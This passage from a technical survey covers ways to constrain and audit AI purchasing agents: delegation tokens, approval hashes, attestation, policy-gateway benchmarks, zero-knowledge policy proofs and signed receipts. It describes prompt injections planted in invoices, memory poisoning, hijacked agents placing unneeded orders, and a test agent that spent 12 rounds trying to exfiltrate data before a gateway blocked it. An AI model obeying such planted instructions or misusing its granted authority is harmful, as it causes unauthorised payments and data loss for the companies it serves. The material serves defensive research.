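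An open mandate can also permit repeated payments up to a total. The verifier then has to check that the new amount plus everything already spent doesn't exceed that total, which is the rule S + a ≤ B again. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a design that reserves the amount against both the per-payment and total limits before it issues a single-use credential.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires verifiers to make all these checks in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the rest of their work. It also forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the first, so that the agent doesn't buy the same thing twice. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a hijacked agent may ignore the rule, so the verifier has to keep count as well. These details may change, since AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol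 Documentation* says that standardisation will continue in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

### Passing part of the authority to a sub-agent

The purchasing agent might hand its paper orders to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent borrows the agent's credential, it gets all of the agent's authority. AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation between agents, but several research designs handle it with a chain of credential tokens (signed statements of who an agent is and what it may do). In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token contains the hash of the token before it, and the chain must start with a human user.

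Each token should grant no more than its parent. Suppose a parent token has action a, resource r, a budget of b calls, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, meaning the number of further times the authority may pass on. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept a child token only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

For example, the purchasing agent might hold a token for ten payments from the company account until 5 p.m., with a depth of two. It could give the sub-agent a token for three payments until noon, with a depth of one. A token that lasted until 6 p.m. would fail the test. Because the depth must fall at every step, no chain can continue indefinitely. The gateway works back from the sub-agent's token to the original, checking at each step that the signature is valid, the authority has narrowed and the token has not been withdrawn. It never relies on an earlier check of the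 chain.

This rule keeps the resource fixed, so the agent cannot use it to confine the sub-agent to the paper supplier. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, allows that kind of narrowing. There a scope consists of permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D and prohibited combinations of actions X. Combining the parent's scope with the limits of the sub-agent's role gives

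(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The sub-agent can do only what both scopes permit, and every prohibition in either scope applies to it. Software outside the agents calculates the resulting scope. Muruaga proves that the resources within a compromised agent's reach can't grow further down the chain, provided each sub-agent's budget also counts what the agents above it have already used.

Sub-agents also have to share one total, as copies of the agent do. If b′ ≤ b were the only rule, an agent allowed ten payments could allow each of two sub-agents ten.

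These chains worked as intended in all of the designers' own tests. Muruaga ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the system refused all 76 scenarios that it was supposed to refuse. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried nine times to enlarge or reuse delegated authority, and every attempt failed. *AIP* (2026), which describes an identity protocol for agents, reports that the protocol rejected all 600 attacks in six categories and that each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token.

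### Tying a person's approval to the exact payment

Suppose the agent asks the manager to approve $7,000 for a listed furniture supplier. If the system records only that she approved a furniture payment, the agent could use her approval to pay $9,000.

Muruaga's system scores each action by a weighted sum of how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive its data are. An action that scores above a threshold needs a single-use approval token containing a hash of the action, its parameters and the session. If an approved payment is changed from $7,000 to $9,000, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) lists several similar designs. One is a Microsoft specification that does not accept a language model's output as human approval. Another, *SUDP* (2026), also keeps the credential away from the agent. The user signs one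 operation, and a custodian that holds the bank credential carries out only that operation.

The hash can't help if the manager sees something different from what she signs. An agent that writes its own approval screen could display $700 above a hash of a $7,000 payment. AP2 therefore requires ordinary code, with no language model, to display the payment and collect the approval.

Muruaga tested the full system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval. When a simulated person could approve those actions, the drop was 8.6 points. A real person would be slower and would sometimes approve the wrong action.

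### Checking the program as well as the key

A signature identifies a key but not the software that uses it. An attacker who has altered the payment program may still receive genuine authorisations. Attestation addresses this by giving the gateway cryptographic evidence of which code is running. The gateway sends a fresh nonce. A component that the payment program cannot alter hashes the program's code, then signs the hash together with the nonce. The gateway checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing a signed hash made before the program was altered.

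Attestation does not detect prompt injection. A malicious line in an invoice changes the text the model reads but not the program's code, so the code's hash stays the same.

### Adding one layer at a time

In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much these checks add to ordinary access control. They generated 2,000 synthetic requests and ran each one through six configurations. Of these requests, 1,093 were adversarial and fell into eight families, including prompt injection, privilege escalation and compromised credentials. Another 555 should have been approved. The remaining 352 were not adversarial but asked for a tool or data that the requester's role did not permit.

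| Configuration | What it checks | Attacks blocked | Prevention | False denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based access | Whether the role permits the tool and data | 737 | 67.4% | 0 |
| Tenant binding | Also whether the target belongs to the requester's own organisation | 790 | 72.3% | 0 |
| Policy | Also the trust level of delegated requests and a risk score | 815 | 74.6% | 26 |
| Credentials | Policy plus an Ed25519 signature | 823 | 75.3% | 26 |
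| Attestation | Policy plus an attestation report | 823 | 75.3% | 26 |
| Combined | Policy plus both | 823 | 75.3% | 26 |

The policy layer blocked 78 more attacks than role-based access. A well-configured conventional access list would also stop 53 of those, which were attempts to reach another organisation's data, so the gain from contextual policy was the other 25.

Of ten sets of requests from the same generator, the main set was the hardest for role-based access. Across all ten, the average prevention rate was 70.5% with role-based access, 74.3% with tenant binding, 76.7% with policy and 77.5% with cryptographic checks. The configurations ranked in the same order on every set.

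In the main set, 270 attacks succeeded in every configuration. They included 84 of 145 attempts to poison the agent's memory and 96 of 206 prompt injections. All 270 requested a permitted tool, at a permitted level of sensitivity, within the requester's own organisation. The only sign that they were attacks was a raised risk score, which was rarely high enough to trigger a refusal.

### Why cryptography added only eight

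The adversarial requests included 101 that used compromised credentials. The policy had already blocked 93 of these because they were for privileged tools or had low trust levels. The other eight had a legitimate role, tool, organisation and trust level, so no rule based on those attributes could have blocked them without also blocking genuine requests with the same attributes.

Six of the eight requests had a token signed with an attacker's key, so they failed the signature check against the issuer's public key. The other two had a genuine token taken from another request. The issuer signs each request's identifier into its token, so those two failed because the identifiers did not match.

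The number eight depends heavily on how Ali and colleagues built the set. If more of the forged requests had asked for ordinary tools, the policy would have missed more of them and the signature check would have made a bigger difference. Ali and colleagues say that the small increase does not measure the overall value of cryptography. A company whose attackers forge ordinary-looking requests should expect a larger benefit.

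Attestation blocked the same eight because the generator had given every compromised request both a bad credential and a tampered program. To compare the two checks separately, Ali and colleagues regenerated these requests with a bad credential, a tampered program or both, in equal proportions. Across ten sets, 92 of the regenerated requests got past the policy. The credential check blocked 61 of them, attestation blocked 58, and the two together blocked all 92. Either check could stop 27 of the requests, and only the credential check could stop another 34. Only attestation could stop the remaining 31, so checking credentials alone would have let through about a third.

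### The price of a stricter threshold

The policy layer wrongly refused 26 of the 555 requests it should have approved, or 4.7%. Twenty were delegated requests below the required trust level, and six had too high a risk score. Signatures and attestation added no false denials, but the generator never gave a legitimate request a bad token. In practice, some legitimate requests would fail these checks. Lan and colleagues note that a verifier can wrongly reject valid mandates if its clock disagrees with the issuer's, and they suggest a tolerance of about five seconds.

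The risk score runs from 0 to 100:

R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 0.20 × 100(1 − t)

Here t is the request's trust level, between 0 and 1. The gateway refuses any request that scores above a threshold, and the main results use 75. Other thresholds gave very different results under the policy configuration:

| Threshold | Attacks prevented | Honest requests refused |
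|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 40 | 98.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 blocked 92 more attacks and refused 77 more honest requests. Ali and colleagues conclude that operators should set the threshold below 75 if one successful attack harms them more than about 0.84 false denials.

That figure is misleading for most companies, because the test set had about twice as many attacks as honest requests. Suppose the purchasing agent receives one attack for every 1,000 honest payments. At the same rates, moving to 60 would refuse about 139 more honest payments and stop 0.08 more attacks, or roughly 1,650 honest payments refused for each extra attack stopped. The company might accept that for very large payments, but probably not for routine ones. The real curve could also be quite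 different, since the user-risk part of the score was random in this experiment.

### How long the signatures take

Ali and colleagues' implementation took a median of 0.023 milliseconds to sign a message with Ed25519 and 0.067 to verify one. Verifying an attestation report took 0.0014 milliseconds, partly because the prototype used a shared secret key, which is much faster than using a public-key signature. The combined configuration took about 0.1 milliseconds per request, mostly because it also signed and verified a record of every decision.

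The other designs are similarly fast. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao verified a token in 0.08 milliseconds and a three-level delegation chain in 0.15. Muruaga's full set of checks finished within 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Lan and colleagues' verifier was slower, at 3.7 milliseconds, including 2.5 for the signature and 1.0 for the nonce. None of these figures includes network time, which will probably matter more if the authorisation service runs on another machine. But in *AIP*'s test of several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for only 0.086% of the total delay.

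Storing nonces also takes little memory, though more than Lan and colleagues suggest. They report a peak of about 12 megabytes at 10,000 payments a second, but their test lasted only ten seconds. Keeping each nonce for 60 seconds at that rate would take about 72 megabytes, which is still small for a server.

### Replaying the attacks in AgentDojo

Ali and colleagues designed both the synthetic attacks and the policy that blocked them, so they also tested a gateway on AgentDojo. The gateway checked no signatures and applied two rules. The destination of any action with an outside effect had to appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory. High-risk actions, such as deleting something or changing a password, needed a matching word in the request.

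The researchers tested the gateway without a live model, by submitting the benchmark's own reference calls for each attack as if the agent had obeyed it completely. Of the 949 pairs of a user task and an attack, 588 gave results that could be judged. Most of the others had no reference calls to replay. The gateway blocked the attacker's goal in 523 of the 588 pairs, or 88.9%, and left 91 of the 97 user tasks unaffected.

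The gateway blocked 143 of 144 attacks in banking but only 79 of 120 in travel. The travel attacks that got through asked for things like a calendar entry or a hotel review, which have no suspicious destination. In Slack, the gateway allowed a phishing link because the recipient was a real colleague. Five of the six affected user tasks involved inviting someone whose email address the agent had found on a web page. If the gateway accepted such addresses, an attacker could plant one.

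A pair counted as blocked if the gateway refused at least one of the attack's reference calls, so an attacker might still reach the same goal another way. The gateway allowed all the reference calls for the 91 user tasks, but that doesn't show that a live agent would complete them.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran live models on all 949 pairs, using a system that also checks where a payee's details came from. The share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. They ran each condition only once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

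They also compared their system with Progent, in which a model writes the policy while the agent is running. With GPT-4o and no attack, their system let agents complete 78.4% of tasks. Progent let them complete 68.0%, because its generated rules often blocked legitimate values. Muruaga gave Progent hand-written policies and found it about as useful as his own design, so much of the false-denial problem may depend on who writes the rules.

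### Valid signatures on an unwanted payment

The tokens in Ali and colleagues' study are weaker than the six-field authorisation. The issuer signs the request's identifier, the role and the organisation, but not the operation, so the policy has to catch a changed operation. The tokens don't expire and the prototype keeps no list of used ones, so an exact copy of a valid request passes. An expiry time and a nonce would fix that, but no choice of fields would reveal a stolen signing key.

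A hijacked agent can misuse its authority without stealing anything. Suppose a malicious line in an invoice causes the purchasing agent to order another $4,800 of paper that the company does not need. The manager's grant covers paper from this supplier, so the service issues a genuine authorisation, and the order passes all five of the gateway's checks.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier cannot stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate. Aviv and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AP2's second version, because it protects a mandate after signing but not the catalogue entries, messages and tool results that shaped it. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to attack, so they built a testbed and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

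Muruaga's results show how overly broad authority contributes to this. He inserted the attacker's tool call into the agent's run after its first legitimate call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Of 609 attacks, 18 still succeeded, and in 14 of those 18 the attacker wanted the same type of action that the user's task required. In 12 of the 14, that action was creating a calendar event.

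Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's check on where a payee came from wouldn't stop the extra order of paper, because the supplier is genuine and the company simply doesn't need the paper. The company could require the amount to match a purchase order that an employee had entered, so the gateway could check it against something other than what the agent had read.

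## Proving that an action meets a written policy

A signature shows who authorised a payment but not whether the payment obeys the company's rules. So far, the gateway has checked this itself. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that the agent instead attach a certificate of validity, a short proof that the payment satisfies the policy, before the payment runs. The gateway would refuse the payment if the proof failed the check.

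The proposal, from June 2026, translates logic into arithmetic and outlines how to connect the result to existing proof systems. Gabbay gives no timings and lists benchmarks as future work, so evidence on how much computation the proofs need has to come from other systems.

### Turning a rule into a number

Cryptographic proof systems work on equations between numbers, so they can't directly handle a rule like "the supplier is on the list". Gabbay therefore gives every logical statement a number that is 0 if the statement is true and positive if it is false.

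| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| x equals y | (x − y)² |
| A and B | A's number plus B's number |
| A or B | A's number times B's number |
| x is within a range | 0 if it is, 1 if it is not |
| A holds for every entry in a list | The sum of A's numbers over the list |

Suppose the purchasing agent may pay only suppliers 17 and 23, and at most $5,000. In logic, the policy for supplier s and amount a is (s = 17 or s = 23) and a ≤ 5,000. Writing r(a) for the range check, this becomes

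(s − 17)² × (s − 23)² + r(a).

A payment of $4,200 to supplier 23 gives 36 × 0 + 0 = 0, so it passes. The same amount to supplier 20 gives 9 × 9 + 0 = 81 and fails. A payment of $6,000 to supplier 23 gives 36 × 0 + 1 = 1 and also fails. A larger positive result does not indicate a worse violation.

The translation works because none of these numbers can be negative. Their sum is therefore zero only if all of them are zero, which matches "and", and their product is zero if at least one of them is, which matches "or". The differences are squared so that they can't cancel out. If the rule required two equalities and used plain differences, a payment that was 1 too high on the first and 1 too low on the second would pass, because the differences would add up to zero.

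The same method can cover multi-step calculations. In Gabbay's exponentiation example, to show that 2² = 4, the prover (whoever makes the proof) also has to list 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2, and each later entry points to the one it builds on. The company could treat its $20,000 daily budget similarly. After four payments of $4,900, the agent would list the running totals 4,900, 9,800, 14,700 and 19,600, and the policy would require each total to equal the previous one plus the new payment. If the agent added a fifth payment but left the total at 19,600, that entry would contribute 4,900², or about 24 million. If it wrote the correct total of 24,500, the range check would contribute 1.

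An agent can fail this test even when its action obeys the policy. In one of Gabbay's examples, a prover correctly states that 2² = 4 but leaves out the earlier steps, and the check rejects it. A similar omission by the purchasing agent would lead to a false denial. The check can also approve an action that breaks the policy, because the arithmetic doesn't stop the agent from leaving a payment off the list. To prevent this, the gateway has to supply the list, or a hash of it, from its own records.

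### Numbers that wrap round

Many proof systems use a finite field instead of ordinary integers. The simplest kind contains the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. Computers can do this arithmetic quickly, but the argument about sums of squares no longer holds.

For example, suppose a policy requires the supplier number to be 23 and the order number on the invoice to match the company's records. A payment's supplier number is off by 2 and its order number by 3. The squares of these differences add up to 4 + 9 = 13, so the payment fails over the integers. With p = 13, the remainder is 0 and the payment passes. Real systems use much larger primes, but a dishonest prover chooses some of the numbers and can search for a combination that makes the sum a multiple of p. The rule for "or" is safer because a product is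 zero modulo a prime only if one of its factors is.

Gabbay suggests using proof systems that can handle integers, such as Zinc. Designers can also keep the equations separate instead of adding them up, or multiply each one by a random number that the prover learns only after fixing the values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a particular language model produced a given text, using arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion. Each of its equations comes with limits that keep both sides below the prime, so an equation that holds in the field also holds over the integers.

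Range checks need a different fix, because a finite field has no useful notion of "less than". In arithmetic modulo a prime p, −1,000 is the same number as p − 1,000. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) proves that an amount is under a cap by showing that both the amount and the cap minus the amount lie between 0 and 2³². For a $6,000 payment and a $5,000 cap, the cap minus the amount is −1,000, which becomes p − 1,000. That is far outside the range, so the prover can't complete the proof.

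### The certificate and the four steps

Gabbay's certificate has six parts:

- an identifier for the policy and for the version of the compiler that translated it
- the proposed action, here a payment of $4,200 to supplier 23
- the public data that the gateway needs for the check, such as the current limit
- the verifier key, with which the gateway checks proofs for this policy
- a hash of the proof system's settings
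- the proof

The proof shows that some private data w exists for which R(pub, w) = 0, where pub is the public data and R is the arithmetic form of the policy for this action. The company and the agent produce the proof in four steps.

1. The company writes the policy as a formal statement.
2. A compiler combines that statement with the details of the action and translates the result into equations.
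3. The agent, or another program working for it, produces a proof that private data satisfying the equations exists.
4. The gateway checks the proof with the approved verifier key and refuses the payment if the check fails.

The gateway doesn't have to trust the agent or have information about how it works. But the agent supplies the certificate, so a hijacked agent could name an old policy with a $50,000 limit and attach a valid proof for it. The gateway therefore has to check the policy identifier, the key and the settings against its own approved list. In Gopalakrishna's system, the people responsible for policy sign every rule with their own key, and the gateway checks that signature each time it reads the rule. This prevents a compromised agent from registering a cap of two billion and complying with that instead.

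The six parts include neither a nonce nor an expiry time, so an agent could attach one certificate to ten identical payments unless the company adds these to the public data. Gopalakrishna ties each proof to the rule version, the order, the two agents involved and a nonce from the gateway. In tests, the gateway rejected valid proofs that were reused with a different nonce or a different order.

The gateway must also send the bank exactly the action named in the certificate. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* distinguishes evidence that somebody authorised an action from evidence that the action took place, and a certificate of validity does not provide the latter.

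### Short proofs and secret inputs

A proof is succinct if it is short and quick to check compared with the calculation behind it. For such a proof, Gabbay turns each row of numbers, such as the running totals, into a polynomial that takes those values at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. The claim that every entry obeys the policy then becomes a claim that two polynomials are equal.

Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the verifier can test whether the two sides agree at one random point instead of checking every entry. If the degree is a million and the verifier chooses among 2¹²⁴ points, roughly the number available for this purpose in Sable, a false claim passes with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The prover has to commit to its polynomials before it learns the point, or it could choose polynomials that agree there. In practice, the software derives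 the point by hashing what the prover has already sent, so the prover and verifier don't need to exchange messages.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. A proof can be succinct without having this property. Each of Sable's proofs, for example, leaks a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal all its weights (the numbers that define the model). Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

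Hiding the inputs can add little computation. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes VEIL, a compiler from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to one family of proof systems with about 3% more proving work. Dalal also used Claude to check VEIL's main theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

In Gopalakrishna's case study, a trading agent prepares an order worth $7.35 million for a client whose limit is $10 million. A separate risk agent has to confirm that the order is within the limit but doesn't need to know the client's business. It receives a commitment (a value that fixes the amount without revealing it) and a proof, and learns only that the order is small enough. On one ordinary processor core, a 32-bit proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 milliseconds to check, and it was 608 bytes long. These timings are for a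 single range statement, and a cap needs two, so the full check probably takes up to twice as long.

An agent whose model has been hijacked can still claim that an order of $12.5 million is within the limit, but it can't produce a valid proof for that order. Gopalakrishna made 2,000 random attempts to forge part of a proof in a slower version of the system, and none succeeded. This tested the code more than the cryptography, since random guessing is a poor attack and the security rests on older mathematical results.

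### Proving the code, running a virtual machine or asking a solver

Gabbay compares certificates of validity with proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that the program satisfies the recipient's safety policy. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times. But this method requires the code and a way to prove things about it, and nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will never request a $6,000 payment. A certificate avoids this problem because it covers one action and treats the agent as a black box, but the agent therefore needs a new certificate for every payment.

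Zero-knowledge virtual machines, such as RISC Zero and Jolt, take an ordinary program and produce a proof that it ran correctly. The company could write its payment check in a familiar programming language and have the virtual machine prove that the check returned "allow". Its programmers would probably find this easier than writing formal logic. But the proof covers the steps of a general-purpose machine, so it is usually much larger than a few equations about a supplier and an amount. Gabbay's approach compiles the logic directly, so the policy can state what must be true without saying how to compute it.

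*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, from May 2026, does not require a proof from the agent. Its designers worried that a model could write a valid proof about one action and then carry out another. Their gateway reads the parameters from the action itself, adds the current state and the rules, and uses Z3, which Dobrin and Chmiel also used on their kernel, to check whether all of these can be true together. If they can't, the gateway refuses the action.

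The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, while a language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds, including the time to write out its reasoning. In the money-transfer tests, the solver scored 100% accuracy with all five agent models that completed them, while the judge's accuracy ranged from 43% to 100%. The designers built only a few scenarios and describe them as illustrations of the mechanism, so these scores do not estimate the solver's accuracy in other settings.

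In a longer test, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. Once the agent was on the internal network, the gateway let it read the data. The gateway then marked the session and refused every attempt to switch to the public network, and the agent eventually gave up.

Checking that an action can be consistent with the rules is weaker than proving that it must satisfy them. If a payment request left out the amount, the solver could fill in $1 and find no conflict. The design avoids this by accepting only requests in a fixed format and treating every parameter as a constant. An operator who adds a new kind of action needs to preserve both.

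The solver suits the purchasing company better because the gateway already has the supplier, the amount and the policy, so it can check them directly. A certificate is worth considering when the gateway lacks some of this information.

### Proofs that a named model produced an output

Most recent progress has been on proving which model produced a response, not whether an action meets a policy. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. A customer could use such a proof to detect that a routing service had secretly substituted a cheaper model, or that an attacker had altered the output in transit.

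A proof of inference can confirm that the right model requested $6,000 for supplier 20, but it doesn't show that the request meets a policy. The proof would still be valid if a malicious line in an invoice had caused the model to make the request. It also doesn't guarantee the amount of computing behind an answer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider with secret weights can disguise a small model as a large one and still produce valid proofs.

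They also take far more computation than proofs about a single number. Sable needs 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters. That is about 50 times as long as running the model, and it costs roughly 6 cents. FlashProve handles a much larger model, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves a batch of 24 passages of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds. By default, each of those proofs covers only the next token, while a payment request may contain dozens of tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt on an ordinary server.

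*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole agent run at once, including the results that its tools returned. For a tool on another company's server, the proof can include evidence that the server sent the data. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured an older system, zkLLM, on a model with only seven billion parameters, which gives an idea of the progress since then.

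| What the proof covers | Source | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit range statement | Gopalakrishna | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| A coding assistant's run, with tool results | Wang and colleagues | 99.7 s | 0.28 s |
| 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B | Solberg | 92.5 s | 18.8 s |
| An output of Llama-2-7B, using zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 388.3 s | 2.36 s |

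The rows give only a rough comparison because the hardware and the lengths of text differ. By Solberg's own estimate, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster processor. In August 2026 Gopalakrishna called proofs of inference far too slow for agents, citing a time of about 15 minutes. Sable's minute and a half is much faster, but it would still be a long wait before every tool call.

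A further difficulty is that Sable and FlashProve prove a version of the model that uses only integers, while providers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from run to run. Sable's integer version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. To get these proofs for its purchasing agent, a company would have to run the integer version in production, and that version might sometimes request different payments. Song proposes proving random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation instead. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work in every response and might still pass the check.

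### When a proof beats running the check again

A proof is wasted effort for the purchasing agent's basic limits. The gateway needs the payee and the amount to send the payment, so it can check them against the limits directly. In the tests in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, a simple rule lookup took about a thousandth of a millisecond. Checking Gopalakrishna's proof takes around 900 times as long, not counting the time needed to make the proof.

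The best reason to use a zero-knowledge proof is to keep data private. The purchasing company might want to show its bank that a payment fits within the remaining budget without disclosing its other payments that day. If the bank trusted the company, a signed statement would be enough. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for most of that trust, but the bank still has to know that the list of payments behind the proof is complete.

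Even perfect proofs can leak information through the choice and timing of requests. If the risk agent in Gopalakrishna's example could request a proof for any cap, it could halve the possible range each time and find a 32-bit amount in 32 requests. Letting a separate team set the caps prevents this. Observers can still see who requested a check and when, and a burst of checks may reveal that a client is trading heavily.

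A proof can also help when checking the policy takes a lot of computation. Suppose the company's policy requires a search through ten million old invoices for duplicates. One machine could do the search and prove the result, and the gateway, the bank and an auditor could each check the proof without repeating the search. Whether this saves time depends on the proof system. Solberg's software runs the model on the 4,096-token example in 1.86 seconds on its graphics processor, while checking the proof takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Anybody with the weights and a similar graphics processor could redo the calculation in a tenth of the time, so the proof is useful to people who lack one or the other.

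The bank can run the check on its own computer if it has the payment, the list and the limit, even if it doesn't trust the company's gateway. It needs a proof only if the company won't share some of the inputs or the check takes too much computing power to repeat. Most of the purchasing agent's rules meet neither condition. Agents that work across several companies, each with its own secrets, are more likely to need proofs.

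### A valid proof of the wrong thing

The formula for suppliers 17 and 23 contains a mistake. A payment of −$4,200 to supplier 23 gives 0, because −4,200 is less than 5,000. Depending on the bank's software, a negative payment might cause an error or take money from the supplier. Whoever wrote the policy surely meant amounts between $0 and $5,000, but the formal rule omits the lower limit, and the proof covers only that rule. Gabbay says that mathematics and cryptography cannot close this gap on their own and that organisations need to review and audit their policies. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* has the same limitation, since its solver shows only that an action violates none of the written rules, and an agent can exploit any omission in them.

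Some policies can't be stated formally. Gopalakrishna gives the example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. If a language model makes that judgement, a proof can show which model gave which answer, but not that the answer was right.

The compiler can also introduce mistakes. If it dropped the range check, the formula for a $6,000 payment to supplier 23 would give 0, and the agent could produce a valid certificate for that payment. The company can catch simple errors like this by running the compiled policy on payments whose correct result it knows, including ones that should fail. Subtler errors need specialised tests. Solberg constructed two false proofs that Sable rejects but would have accepted if certain limits in its equations had been slightly looser. Lean proofs cover FlashProve's protocol, but its developers have only tested the programs that implement it, so a programming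 error could still undermine a correct design.

Finally, the inputs may be false. A proof that an amount is under a cap covers only the number the prover committed to, so an agent could commit to $4,200 when the invoice is for $6,000. If the gateway sends the payment itself, it can check the committed number against the actual amount. If it can't see the amount, it needs some other assurance that the number came from the real record. Gopalakrishna combines the proof with an attestation, so that only an approved program can read the record and make the commitment. The system has so far run only with a simulated attestation service, and an attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the record it read was true.

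Suppose a fraudster posing as supplier 23 persuades a company clerk to change the supplier's bank account. The agent then proposes to pay $4,200 to supplier 23. The formula gives 0, the certificate is valid, and the money goes to the fraudster. Writing the policy in terms of account numbers wouldn't help, because the clerk has put the new account on the approved list. Attestation wouldn't help either, because the attested program would read the same altered record.

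The company can make this fraud harder by adding conditions about the record's history to the policy. For example, it could require that nobody has changed the account in the past 30 days, or that a second employee has confirmed the change by phoning the supplier on its old number. A certificate could then cover the date of the last change and the second employee's signature, but it couldn't establish that the person who answered the phone worked for the supplier.

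## Keeping records of decisions that outsiders can verify

When someone discovers the fraud on supplier 23's account, the company, its bank and perhaps an insurer will want to know what the agent proposed and why the gateway allowed it. Anyone with administrative access could edit the company's ordinary logs before it shares them, but signed receipts are much harder to edit without outsiders noticing.

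### What goes into a receipt

Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a format for the decisions a gateway makes. A receipt for the $4,200 payment might contain these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | Pay |
| Decision | Allow |
| Policy digest | A hash covering the policy files in force |
| Request digest | A hash of the payment request |
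| Time | The gateway's clock reading |
| Issuer | The identifier of the gateway's key |
| Previous receipt | A hash of the receipt before this one |
| Signature | The gateway's signature on all the other fields |

To make the policy digest, the gateway hashes each policy file, lists the names and hashes in sorted order, and hashes the list. Anyone with the files can repeat the calculation, so the company can't later claim that a different limit applied.

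The request digest keeps payment details out of a record that may circulate for years, but a plain hash of a simple value such as an amount is easy to reverse. Someone could hash each of the 500,000 possible amounts up to $5,000, counted in cents, and look for a match. In an optional mode, Farley adds at least 16 random bytes to each hidden field before hashing it, which makes such guessing impractical.

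An "allow" receipt doesn't show that the payment went through. Farley requires a second receipt for that, issued after the bank responds. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, also separates what another system reported from what physically happened. For example, a warehouse system might report a delivery of paper that never arrived.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log much more, including tool parameters, outputs and the plans an agent rejected. Keeping all that indefinitely creates a privacy problem. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive content and erases it after a retention period. Its records still pass verification because their hashes cover only a digest of the content. But once the content is erased, nobody can check whether a decision was right.

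### Three linked payments

Suppose the agent pays three invoices and each receipt contains the hash of the one before it. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Receipt | Payment | Hash of previous receipt | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,800 to the paper supplier | None | 7c1f |
| 2 | $4,200 to supplier 23 | 7c1f | b390 |
| 3 | $3,100 to supplier 17 | b390 | e25a |

An employee who wants to hide the payment to supplier 23 replaces receipt 2 with one for a different supplier. Without the gateway's private key, he can't give it a valid signature. If he has stolen the key, he can sign the new receipt, but its hash is 44d8 and receipt 3 still contains the original's hash, b390, so the auditor finds the mismatch. Deleting receipt 2 or swapping it with receipt 3 would also break the chain.

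But if he had the key, he could also rewrite receipt 3, and the whole chain would verify. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, acknowledges that a key thief can re-sign an edited history starting from any point. The remedy is an outside anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash kept where the company can't change it. If the auditor had stored the hash e25a the evening before, the rewritten chain would not match it. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that blocks overwriting or a transparency log, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain.

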